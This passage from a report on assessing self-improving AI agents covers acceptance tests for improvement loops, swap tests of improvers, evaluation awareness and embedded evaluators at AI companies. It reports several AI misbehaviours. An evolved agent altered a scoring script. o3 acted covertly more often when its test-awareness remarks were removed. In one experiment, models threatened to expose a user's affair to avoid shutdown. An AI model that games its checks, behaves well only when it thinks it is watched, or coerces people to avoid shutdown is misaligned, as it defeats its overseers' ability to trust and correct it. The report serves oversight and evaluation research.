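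The researchers tested REUSE on a small problem, predicting a type of forest cover from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a prediction program. They did 30 runs with a test set of 2,000 examples and 30 with 10,000. They counted an acceptance as false if the change did not improve results on 50,000 other examples that no method could access.

| Acceptance rule | False acceptances, 2,000 examples | Final gain in points | False acceptances, 10,000 examples | Final gain in points |
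|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| 5% risk for each proposal | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| 5% risk split equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

A method that based its next proposals on a random choice among the four best versions had the highest false-acceptance rate, 20.7%. The simple rule of accepting the highest-scoring version was wrong almost as often with the smaller test set, yet its final systems were as good as those from REUSE. An operator who needs only a better agent at the end might therefore not need REUSE. But if the specification requires every accepted change to help, the simple rule would have violated it in all 30 runs with 2,000 examples.

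The experiment does not isolate what made REUSE succeed. Splitting the risk equally also produced no false acceptances, even though the improver saw the scores and the method has no guarantee under reuse. Unlike the others, REUSE's improver could also develop a draft on separate data and submit it only when it looked clearly better there. Without this stage, REUSE accepted 1.0 change per run with 2,000 examples, compared with 3.2 in the main experiment. Much of its progress with the smaller test set may therefore have come from the development data.

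Another comparison does show that the final test matters. Sun and colleagues weakened the development stage so that more poor proposals reached the final test. With that test in place, REUSE rejected all 9 submitted proposals that brought no gain and accepted 47 that helped. When the loop instead accepted every submission, it let in 6 false changes over ten runs.

An assessor can treat a REUSE log as evidence if its conditions hold. The test cases must be a random sample of the work that the specification covers, and neither the improver nor the developer may have used them to build the starting system. The improver may receive only the decisions, so a results file that it could read would void the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the measured score, not other requirements.

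Without new test cases, REUSE can also calculate a lower bound on the total gain since the start. With 10,000 examples, the better of its two bounds averaged 5.33 points when the actual gain averaged 7.19. With 2,000 examples, the bound averaged 3.10 points and the actual gain 7.02. A system could therefore meet a specification that required a 5-point gain without the bound confirming it.

Cai and colleagues offer a different acceptance rule, which turns their condition about failed and already successful tasks into a test by subtracting the possible estimation errors. In the earlier example, a change that added 6 points through failed tasks guaranteed an overall gain of 2 points. If the operator can estimate each of the two effects only to within 1 point and the 20% failure rate only to within 2 points, the guaranteed gain falls to

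6 − 1 − 0.82 × (5 + 1) = 0.08 points

The guaranteed gains add up over successive changes.

This rule can't confirm improvements once the agent's success rate is above a certain ceiling. Suppose an agent already succeeds on 96% of tasks, the operator tolerates an average change of 5 points on those tasks, and the combined estimation error is 1 point. The ceiling is then 100 − 0.96 × 5 − 1 = 94.2%, so the rule can't confirm any further improvement, however good the next proposal is. Three months without an accepted change may therefore mean either that the improver no longer produces good proposals or that the test can't detect them. Cai and colleagues suggest generating another batch of proposals and measuring how many would qualify. If many would, the acceptance test is at fault.

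### Why one run cannot show a better improver

Suppose the agent gained 1 point in January and 8 points in June. The June improver may be better, or the June agent may have been easier to improve, for example because it had just received a tool that it had not yet learned to use.

Chen and colleagues use two systems, A and B, to illustrate the problem. Both score zero, and any improver, old or new, adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If the loop used the earlier improver on A and the later one on B, the record would contain only two of the four possible results.

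| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1, observed | 0.8, not observed |
| Later improver | 0.1, not observed | 0.8, observed |

The observed gains differ by 0.7 although the improvers are equally good. The same two observations would also fit a case in which the later improver adds 0.6 to A and is better. Matching the two systems' scores would not help, since A and B already have the same score. An assessor could also fail to notice that an improver is getting better, because gains tend to shrink as an agent approaches a perfect score.

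Chen and colleagues prove that more runs of the same kind do not solve the problem if the system's state fully determines which improver it has, because every run then pairs A with the earlier improver and B with the later one. Chance can break this link in real systems, but the state almost fully determines the improver in a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted changes. The assessor therefore needs to observe an improver working on a system that the improver did not encounter in the original run.

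### The swap test

An assessor can use a swap test to estimate how much the improver has improved. For the support agent, the assessor starts with one frozen version, including its memory, tools and permissions, and makes identical copies. The January improver works on some copies and the June improver on the others, with the same feedback and budget. When the budget runs out, the assessor freezes the resulting agents and tests them on held-out tasks. The estimate is the difference in average gain between the two groups.

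Before starting, the assessor has to state what the test will estimate. A test that starts from the January agent compares the two improvers only from that starting point. If the requirement is more general, the assessor can choose several starting versions in advance, run both improvers from each, and average the differences between their results.

The assessor also needs to define the budget. Giving each improver twenty proposals does not equalize their budgets if the June improver makes five times as many model calls per proposal. Pu and colleagues recommend matching the budgets and accounting for total cost separately, because an improver can win an equal-budget comparison and still have cost more to develop than it saves.

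In a swap test of MetaRSI, a system that can revise its own improvement method, the original improver and the revised one each worked on a copy of the same released system, with the same budget and sealed test data. The original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. STOP, a program that uses a language model to improve other programs and then itself, produced a revised improver that was better than the original with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The result of a successful swap test may therefore no longer hold if the operator changes the underlying model.

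The test can also be inconclusive. AIDE², which improves AI research agents, compared an agent it had discovered with a human-designed one. Each acted as the improver in three runs from the same start, and the final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The researchers called the result inconclusive, which is the correct verdict if the specification requires the discovered agent to be the better improver. In the same study, an evolved agent altered a scoring script meant for held-out tests, so the assessor should keep the scoring code where neither improver can edit it.

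Two experiments on Hyperagents, one of the systems in the poisoning experiment, do not show whether a later improver would beat an earlier one from the same start. In the first, its developers ran the system with an improver that could change and again with one that stayed fixed. This measures whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but the two runs soon produce different agents. In the second, they moved the evolved improver to new tasks, but the agent it had been improving moved with it, so any advantage could have come from the agent. Chen and colleagues therefore do not count this as a swap test, although two separate readings of the paper had originally classified it as one.

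### What published studies test

An assessor could rely on the developer's published experiments instead of running new ones if those experiments match the developer's claims. Chen and colleagues examined how often such experiments do. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 reported building and testing a loop and claimed an improvement, and 90 of these called their own system recursively self-improving.

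Of those 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used in any selection. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results, and 73% reported a single run or did not state how many they did. Among the 45 studies that claimed accumulating gains, 60% tested versions from different stages of the process.

The evidence for better improvers was weaker. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, and 22 of those comparisons favoured the new process. But only four studies compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with a matched budget. Three more used the same starting point but didn't state that the budgets matched, and seven compared a changing improver with a fixed one over a run. The others froze a different component, compared different methods or reported no comparison.

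These figures depend on how the researchers classified the papers. An AI assistant first classified every study, and a person then classified a random sample of 30 without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 items. A third reader, who did not know which answers were whose, sided with the person on 174 of those. In the corrected sample, 22 studies called their own systems recursively self-improving. Of these, 45% tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, and 14% audited repeated runs.

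The true share with a properly separated test is therefore probably below 60%, though a sample of 22 is too small to give a precise figure. The finding about improvers is more reliable because a second person classified every relevant comparison, and agreed with the original classification of its type in 81% of cases. The census misses any tests that developers ran but did not publish, as well as work that does not use the phrase. But in a separate set of 20 well-known studies, most of them outside the search, only one of the eight that claimed a better improver had run a matched swap test.

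### What an assessor can afford to test

Comparing the first and last versions is easy. If the January and June agents each attempt 1,000 held-out tasks and get different results on 100, the June agent has to win at least 59 of those 100 to pass an ordinary test at the 5% level, which is a gain of 1.8 percentage points. The main difficulty is keeping the January agent available to test. The operator has to save a complete copy of the agent at the start of the period, and the company that hosts the model has to keep offering the same model.

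To check whether gains accumulate, the assessor needs a saved copy of the system from each month but little extra work. The assessor can test all the copies together at the end, so that the improver doesn't see the results while it is still making changes and every version is tested on the same tasks and scored by the same judge. If the assessor reports detailed results each month, the operator may start using them to choose changes, and the tasks would then no longer be held out.

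Repeatability is harder to test in a deployed system, which has only one history. A rerun can use stored customer requests, but the records do not show how customers would have replied to a different agent. The assessor can use simulated customers instead, but the result then depends on how realistic they are. Two successful reruns show that the gain can happen again, but not that it usually will. Where reruns are impractical, Chen and colleagues recommend limiting the claim to the one run that took place. The assessor can still test a requirement such as "the agent improved between January and June", but not one such as "the process reliably improves the agent".

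A swap test can require far more testing. Suppose the June improver's true advantage is 2 points, and the gain from a single run has a standard deviation of 3 points. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level requires about 36 runs of each improver. If each run tries 20 proposals on 300 cases, the 72 runs require 432,000 replies. At 40 requests an hour, live traffic would take 450 days to supply them, so the runs have to use test copies. A developer with large computing resources could run the copies in parallel while the assessor holds the test tasks and watches the procedure.

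For many contracts, this expense would make sense only if the improver's quality mattered in itself, for example because the customer was paying for future improvements. Otherwise, the specification's author could replace "the system gets better at improving" with a minimum gain in the agent over a stated period. If the requirement stays, it must specify the improvers, the starting systems, the budget and the smallest difference that counts. If it requires improver gains to grow, the assessor needs several successive swap tests, precise enough to show that each advantage is larger than the last. Few assessors of a deployed system will be able to run these tests, and without them the verdict on that requirement is inconclusive.

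## What if the system behaves differently when it is being assessed?

Every behavioural test relies on the system behaving much as it does in ordinary use. If the support agent answers 294 of 300 held-out refund questions correctly, the assessor expects it to serve real customers about equally well. That expectation can be wrong even if the records are accurate. The system may detect signs that it is being tested and act differently, or repeated selection may have shaped it to suit the test.

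### The Volkswagen precedent

Regulators have long tested cars' exhaust emissions by running the cars on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. For model years 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road.

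In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments measuring their emissions. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not explain the excess.

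The measurements did not show the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulator tested repaired cars and still found high emissions on the road. Volkswagen admitted what the software did in September 2015, when regulators would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

The emission limit applied to the laboratory test, so a high reading on the road did not in itself break it. The cars broke a separate rule against devices that weaken emission controls in normal driving. A specification for an AI system can also be limited to test results. For example, a system could meet a requirement to "score 98% on the refund test" even if it did worse with customers. A requirement to "answer 98% of customers' refund questions correctly" would cover that gap.

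### How often models recognise a test

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell tests from real use and adapt to the difference. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, lists four recent models whose developers reported such remarks: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark.

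Counting remarks misses recognition that the model does not write down. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore also examined activations, the internal numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Researchers can build a detector, called a probe, from the difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts. Using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic found unwritten recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written remarks. A later analysis with another such tool found signs of recognition 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. Because the tools differ, these figures do not show that recognition became more common. A probe can also mistake artificial-sounding text for recognition.

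To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and counted how often it then acted covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about testing, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. More recently, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to recognising tests in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

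An effect as large as the one in o3 could change whether a system is judged to meet its specification. If a specification allowed covert actions in at most 15% of such tasks, o3 would have met it with its reasoning intact and violated it with the remarks about being tested removed. But even with its reasoning intact, o3 acted covertly in 13.2% of cases, so recognising the test did not hide the problem completely.

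A run of successes is also weaker evidence if the agent recognises some of the trials as tests. In the worst case, a trial it recognises provides no evidence about ordinary use. If the agent recognised 6.5% of 299 clean trials, leaving 280, the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1% to 1.1%. If it recognised 80%, leaving 60, the bound would rise to 5%. These figures assume that the agent recognises a random selection of trials, but the requests most likely to expose a violation may also be the easiest to recognise, because ordinary customers rarely make them.

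### Disagreement over what such tests show

Apollo Research wants evaluators without access to a model's internals to assume that the model always recognises that it is being assessed and that this always affects the results. This cautious working rule goes further than the measurements, which showed signs of recognition in a minority of cases.

Other researchers doubt the tests because they think the methods are weak. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on studies of scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The institute found that many of these studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and exaggerated their conclusions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, and some models threatened to reveal the user's affair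 to avoid being shut down. The researchers had deliberately removed the harmless ways of avoiding shutdown, so the result showed what the models could do under pressure but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

Researchers who run such tests reply that extreme cases help identify real dangers. Some also object to the breadth of the criticism. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, complained of being "lumped in" with the institute's claims. The institute had noted a strong control condition in a study he led, and it acknowledged in its report that its criticisms do not apply to every paper. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, thinks the useful questions are how likely the behaviour is, what conditions make it more likely and what mechanism produces it.

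The two criticisms imply errors in opposite directions. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, while a contrived scenario may produce misconduct that would never arise in use. An assessor therefore cannot correct a test result simply by adding a safety margin to the failure rate. If the requirement is that the agent never threatens a user under any circumstances, one threat in a contrived scenario violates it. But if the requirement limits how often threats occur in ordinary use, the assessor needs to know how often the test conditions arise there.

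### Fitting the test without recognising it

A self-improving system can behave differently in tests and in use without recognising that it is being tested. Suppose every request in the support agent's tests contains an order number. The improver tries 50 prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one, which includes an instruction to look up the order number first. Many real customers leave the number out, and the agent handles their requests badly. A probe for test recognition would find nothing, because the agent follows the same instruction in both settings. Held-out tests would also miss the problem if all their requests contained order numbers.

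An improver that sees only test scores will also tend to keep any versions that behave better when they notice a test, because those versions score higher. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, can have a related effect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for as this training goes on.

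People can apply the same pressure by repairing faults one at a time. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the example of a developer who sees alarming reasoning during training and adds examples of more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but a developer who does it every time a warning sign appears is selecting for models that show no warning signs, and some of those may still have the underlying fault. Apollo therefore proposes that outsiders examine intermediate versions, the training data, and a record of each intervention and what prompted it. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training than afterwards, and nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable.

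In a self-improving system, the improver's log may already contain much of that record. The assessor can list the changes that followed a failed test and try each one on new cases that differ in form from the original. Findings that the assessor shares with the operator can lead to more changes of this kind, which is one reason to keep an audit sealed.

A simple experiment helps to show whether the agent is recognising the tests or has become too closely fitted to them. The assessor first sends the same refund questions from an account labelled as a test and from one that looks like a customer's. If the answers differ, the agent is probably responding to the label. The assessor then keeps the account the same and leaves out the order number. If the answers get worse only then, the agent has probably come to depend on a feature of the tests. The distinction matters for repairing the agent,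 but either fault can violate a requirement that concerns customers.

### What an assessor can do

The most direct response is to judge what the system did when nobody was testing it. A random sample of real conversations includes customers, wording and mistakes that a test author would not think of. But these conversations have no answer key, so somebody has to work out the right answers. The sample may also miss rare situations, such as a customer asking for another customer's address.

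The assessor can test a new version before customers use it by replaying stored customer requests to a frozen copy, with the order data restored to what it was when each request was made. The replay is realistic only until the new version does something the old one did not, such as asking for a photograph of the damage, because the assessor then has to invent the customer's reply.

Unannounced checks also guard against the operator preparing specially, since it might pause the improver or assign extra staff during an announced assessment. The operator agrees to the checks in advance but does not know when they will happen or which accounts the assessor will use. The assessor can use only requests with harmless or reversible consequences, and a repeated pattern may become recognisable. The checks can also alter the system, because an agent that learns from conversations will learn from these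 too.

Outside testing of large AI models before release is usually announced and brief. miclchen records in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. Such brief tests before release cannot show how a system behaves after months of use and further changes.

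Statistically comparing test results with field results is the closest equivalent to measuring the Volkswagens on the road. An assessor could, for example, check 1,000 test requests and 1,000 randomly chosen customer requests, all handled by the same version of the support agent.

| Type of request | Errors in tests | Errors in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16 of 800 (2%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
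| Complex | 14 of 200 (7%) | 42 of 600 (7%) |
| All | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

The overall error rate is 2 percentage points higher in the field, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But within each type of request, the agent does equally well in both settings. The overall rates differ only because complex requests make up a larger share of requests in the field than in the test. The assessor can correct the test's overall rate by weighting the two types as they occur in the field. If the agent had made errors in 14% of complex field requests, the assessor would have needed to look for another cause, such as the agent recognising the test or a difference between the complex requests in the two settings.

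Whoever marks the answers should not know which ones came from tests. Comparing rates of rare failures also requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, an evaluator needs about 23,500 requests each from testing and normal use. At 40 requests an hour, collecting that many from normal use takes more than three weeks.

Examining the model's internals can reveal that it recognises an assessment even when its answers show no sign of this. A probe estimates how often this happens, and suppressing the relevant representations tests whether it affects the model's behaviour. Neither method can prove that the model does not recognise assessments, because a probe finds only the patterns its builders looked for. Both methods also examine only the model, but a self-improving system may have changed its behaviour through a tool or a memory rule.

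These responses need different kinds of access, and the operator cannot always provide it.

| Response | Access the assessor needs | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling ordinary operation | Complete logs from which the assessor draws the sample | The operator, within the limits of customers' privacy |
| Replaying real tasks | Stored requests, a frozen copy and the data as it stood | The operator and the company that hosts the model |
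| Unannounced checks | Standing permission and accounts that resemble customers' | Managers who do not run the system |
| Comparing test and field | Individual results from both, with version identifiers | The operator and whoever ran the tests |
| Examining internals | Raw reasoning, activations and a way to alter them | The model's developer |

Apollo Research argues that evaluators testing whether a model could escape human control should also be able to train the model further and use versions with fewer safeguards. It also argues that outside evaluators should normally get the same kinds of access as a developer's own evaluators. A shop that rents its model from an AI company can't give its assessor this access, so the assessor has to rely on field evidence or on someone else's examination of the model.

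### Evaluators inside AI companies

Public documents rarely contain enough information for an outsider to check a developer's claims. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and could directly verify 21% of the claims from the information released with them. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch harm during a company's internal use. Such tests also miss weaknesses in the procedures around the model, such as monitors that do not cover every deployment.

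In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners set out five conditions for embedding evaluators in companies. They want companies to use several expert organisations that they do not own and whose pay does not depend on their findings, and to protect these organisations from retaliation, including lawsuits. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees and be free to publish their findings and methods. Companies could redact material only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only through a time-limited process.

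Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced arrangements that differ mainly in the depth of access.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and workspace | Selected models, records and staff, within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| People and time | Six METR staff | Six people for four months from Apollo; a six-week pilot by Transluce |
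| Payment | METR accepts none for its risk assessments | Transluce accepts none |
| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold Anthropic shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, while Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, so it still depends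 on them in that way.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo is to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and Transluce is to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, choosing its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire is to study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. If Goodfire works on OpenAI's behalf and under its control, it is not an assessor in the sense used here.

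### Who can redact or delay findings

A company's right to redact can matter a great deal even when the company has no veto. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe which important evidence was missing. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation where they might otherwise have disputed it.

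Redactions can also be minor. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing an earlier model, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between a draft and the published paper, and METR's conclusions did not change.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms Transluce works under. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may request redactions. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and can say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it has access to at least one. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

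Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, do not allow OpenAI to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They also limit the use of conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the monitor's log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

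Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit. But if the system is self-improving, the version described may no longer be in use by the time the report is published, so the report should name the version and the date of the finding.

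Critics consider OpenAI's arrangements much weaker than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that the assessments are narrow in scope, that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Von Arx worries about limited access to employees because they often point out what an outsider has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees that its access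 is not comparable to an employee's, but describes the pilot as a first step towards a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Verifying or falsifying a developer's claims

Access is easier to judge when the assessor has stated what the access is for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) identifies four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. These claims can serve as requirements in a specification, and each needs different evidence.

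| Claim | Evidence that would count against it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training tasks that rewarded subversive behaviour | Training data, attempts and rewards |
| Strong tests suggest no tendency towards subversion | Repeated attempts under realistic conditions | The model, its raw reasoning and test tools |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | One confirmed attempt | Complete records of internal use |
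| Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning | A known example that the monitoring misses | Raw reasoning and the monitoring system |

The claim about internal use does not depend on how the model behaves in tests, so the model recognizing a test cannot directly undermine it. An evaluator can confirm the claim for a past period only if the records are complete and would reveal an attempt. Planted examples can expose weak monitoring, but a monitor that catches them could still miss kinds of reasoning they don't include.

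OpenAI's pilot with Apollo covers all four subjects on paper, but in early December 2026 they disagreed publicly about Apollo's access. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and criticised Apollo for trying to influence decisions while talks continued. Nightingale considered the access insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

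If Meinke's description is right and the scope does not widen, Apollo could still refute the first claim by finding that this part of the training encouraged subversion. It could not confirm the claim for the rest of the training, and it would have no basis for judging whether the model had attempted subversion in internal use.

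## How are results and gaps recorded?

An outsider who can examine only one part of a model's training can neither confirm nor refute a claim about the rest. If the report form allows only "pass" or "fail", the outsider has to choose one without the evidence for either. A pass would discourage further checks, and a fail could lead the developer to repair something that works. An assessor has the same problem with a rollback function that has never been triggered.

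### Established verdict schemes

Telecommunications engineers have for decades used a third verdict, "inconclusive", alongside "pass" and "fail". ITU-T's *Recommendation X.290* (1995), which is also the international standard ISO/IEC 9646-1, describes how laboratories check whether equipment follows a communication protocol. Each test ends in one of the three verdicts, and its author lists in advance which sequences of events lead to which verdict. ETSI uses the same three verdicts. A pass means only that the test found no error, because testing "detects errors rather than their absence". If the line drops halfway through a test, the result is inconclusive because the laboratory has seen neither an error nor the required behaviour.

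Laboratories distinguish an inconclusive result from a test that never ran. Under the guidelines in *Conformance Testing* (1993), a laboratory deselects a test if the product lacks the feature being tested or the feature does not apply. It marks a selected test "not run" if the test is defective, and "inconclusive" if the test has no defect but fails to achieve its purpose.

NIST's security guide SP 800-53A has only two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", according to a vendor's summary, The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3*. Ross and Pillitteri's guide uses the same two findings, and an untested function and a broken one can receive the same finding there.

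The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, divides test results most finely. Its *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema* has five outcomes: passed, failed, cannot tell, inapplicable and untested. "Cannot tell" usually means that an automatic test needs a person's judgement. Each outcome comes with a note of who ran the test, what they tested and which criterion they used. W3C designed the scheme for tools that check whether websites are accessible to disabled people, but it can describe any test. It never became a full W3C standard because too few tools had adopted it when the working group's term ended.

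| Situation | ISO/IEC 9646 and the 1993 guidelines | NIST | W3C's EARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test shows a fault | Fail | Other than satisfied | Failed |
| The test ran, but the result is unclear | Inconclusive | Other than satisfied | Cannot tell |
| Nobody ran the test | Not run | Other than satisfied | Untested |
| The system has nothing to test | Deselected | Neither finding fits | Inapplicable |

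The wording of a requirement can decide which outcome to record. Suppose a system had no faults in March. If its specification requires that "every fault in March leads to a rollback within 24 hours", the requirement had nothing to apply to, which corresponds to W3C's "inapplicable". If the specification instead requires that the system "can roll back within 24 hours", the requirement applies all the time, so the outcome is "untested". Recording either requirement simply as "met" would be misleading.

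The outcome of a test is also different from the verdict on a requirement. W3C's *Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format 1.1* (2026) requires test authors to state what each outcome means for the requirement, because a test can be weaker or stricter than the requirement itself. If a rollback requirement covers every route to customers and the test covers only web chat, a failure proves a violation, but a pass leaves the other routes untested. If the specification allows 24 hours for a rollback and the test allows one, a pass shows that the rollback met the specified limit, but a rollback that fails the test may still have met it.

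Some auditors use more labels. Creadore and Woakz sort claims into verified, supported, preliminary, hypothesis, not established and rejected, and explain that "not established" reflects the limits of their audit, not the absence of a capability. Extra labels can help a reader, but two assessors may disagree about whether a claim is "supported" or "preliminary". Three verdicts (met, violated and inconclusive) are enough if assessors give a reason for every inconclusive verdict.

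### Three questions about one run

A verdict that was correct when an assessor reached it can become unusable within a month. Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, therefore asks three separate questions: what the agent did, what the evidence establishes about it, and whether anyone may still rely on the conclusion. For example, losing a log does not change what the agent did, but it can make it impossible to show what the agent did.

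Gao, of Alibaba Cloud, tested software built on this separation with agents in small simulated businesses. In permission tasks, the agent had to close a support ticket in the name of the person it was acting for. In refund tasks, it had to pay back the right amount despite a planted fault. In clarification tasks, it had to ask a question and wait for a trusted reply before creating a document. Two language models each attempted two forms of each kind of task twice, for a total of 24 runs. In eight more clarification runs, no trusted reply came.

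| Task | Runs | Completed | Pass | Fail | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Clarification, with a reply | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Clarification, without a reply | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 32 | 30 | 23 | 2 | 5 |

Two runs stopped early because of a software conflict after the agent reused an identifier with different settings. Gao counted both runs in the total and did not replace them.

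In the five unresolved runs, the agent asked for clarification, as the task required, but got no answer, so nobody could say which document it should have created. A simpler check that looked only for the finished document marked all five as failures.

A record needs to include effects as well as requests, as one of the permission runs shows. An agent acting for a user named Alice first tried to close a ticket under the name "audit". The simulated business rejected the request, and nothing changed. The agent then closed the ticket as Alice, so the run passed. A checker that treated every request as a completed action would have reported a violation, and one that examined only the final state would have missed the rejected attempt.

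### The arithmetic of unresolved results

With 23 passes, 2 failures and 5 unresolved results, an assessor can report four figures:

lowest possible share of passes = 23/30 = 76.7%

highest possible share of passes = (23 + 5)/30 = 93.3%

share of decided cases that passed = 23/(23 + 2) = 92%

coverage (the share of cases with a decision) = 25/30 = 83.3%

The lowest figure counts every unresolved result as a failure, and the highest counts every one as a pass. These figures leave out the two interrupted runs. Including them as unresolved would widen the range to 23/32 (71.9%) through 30/32 (93.8%) and reduce coverage to 78%. Either choice is defensible if the assessor states it.

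Gao warns that the range for these runs, 76.7% to 93.3%, is based only on counts of labels. It does not bound the agents' true success rate, because the five unresolved runs have no right answer that better records could reveal.

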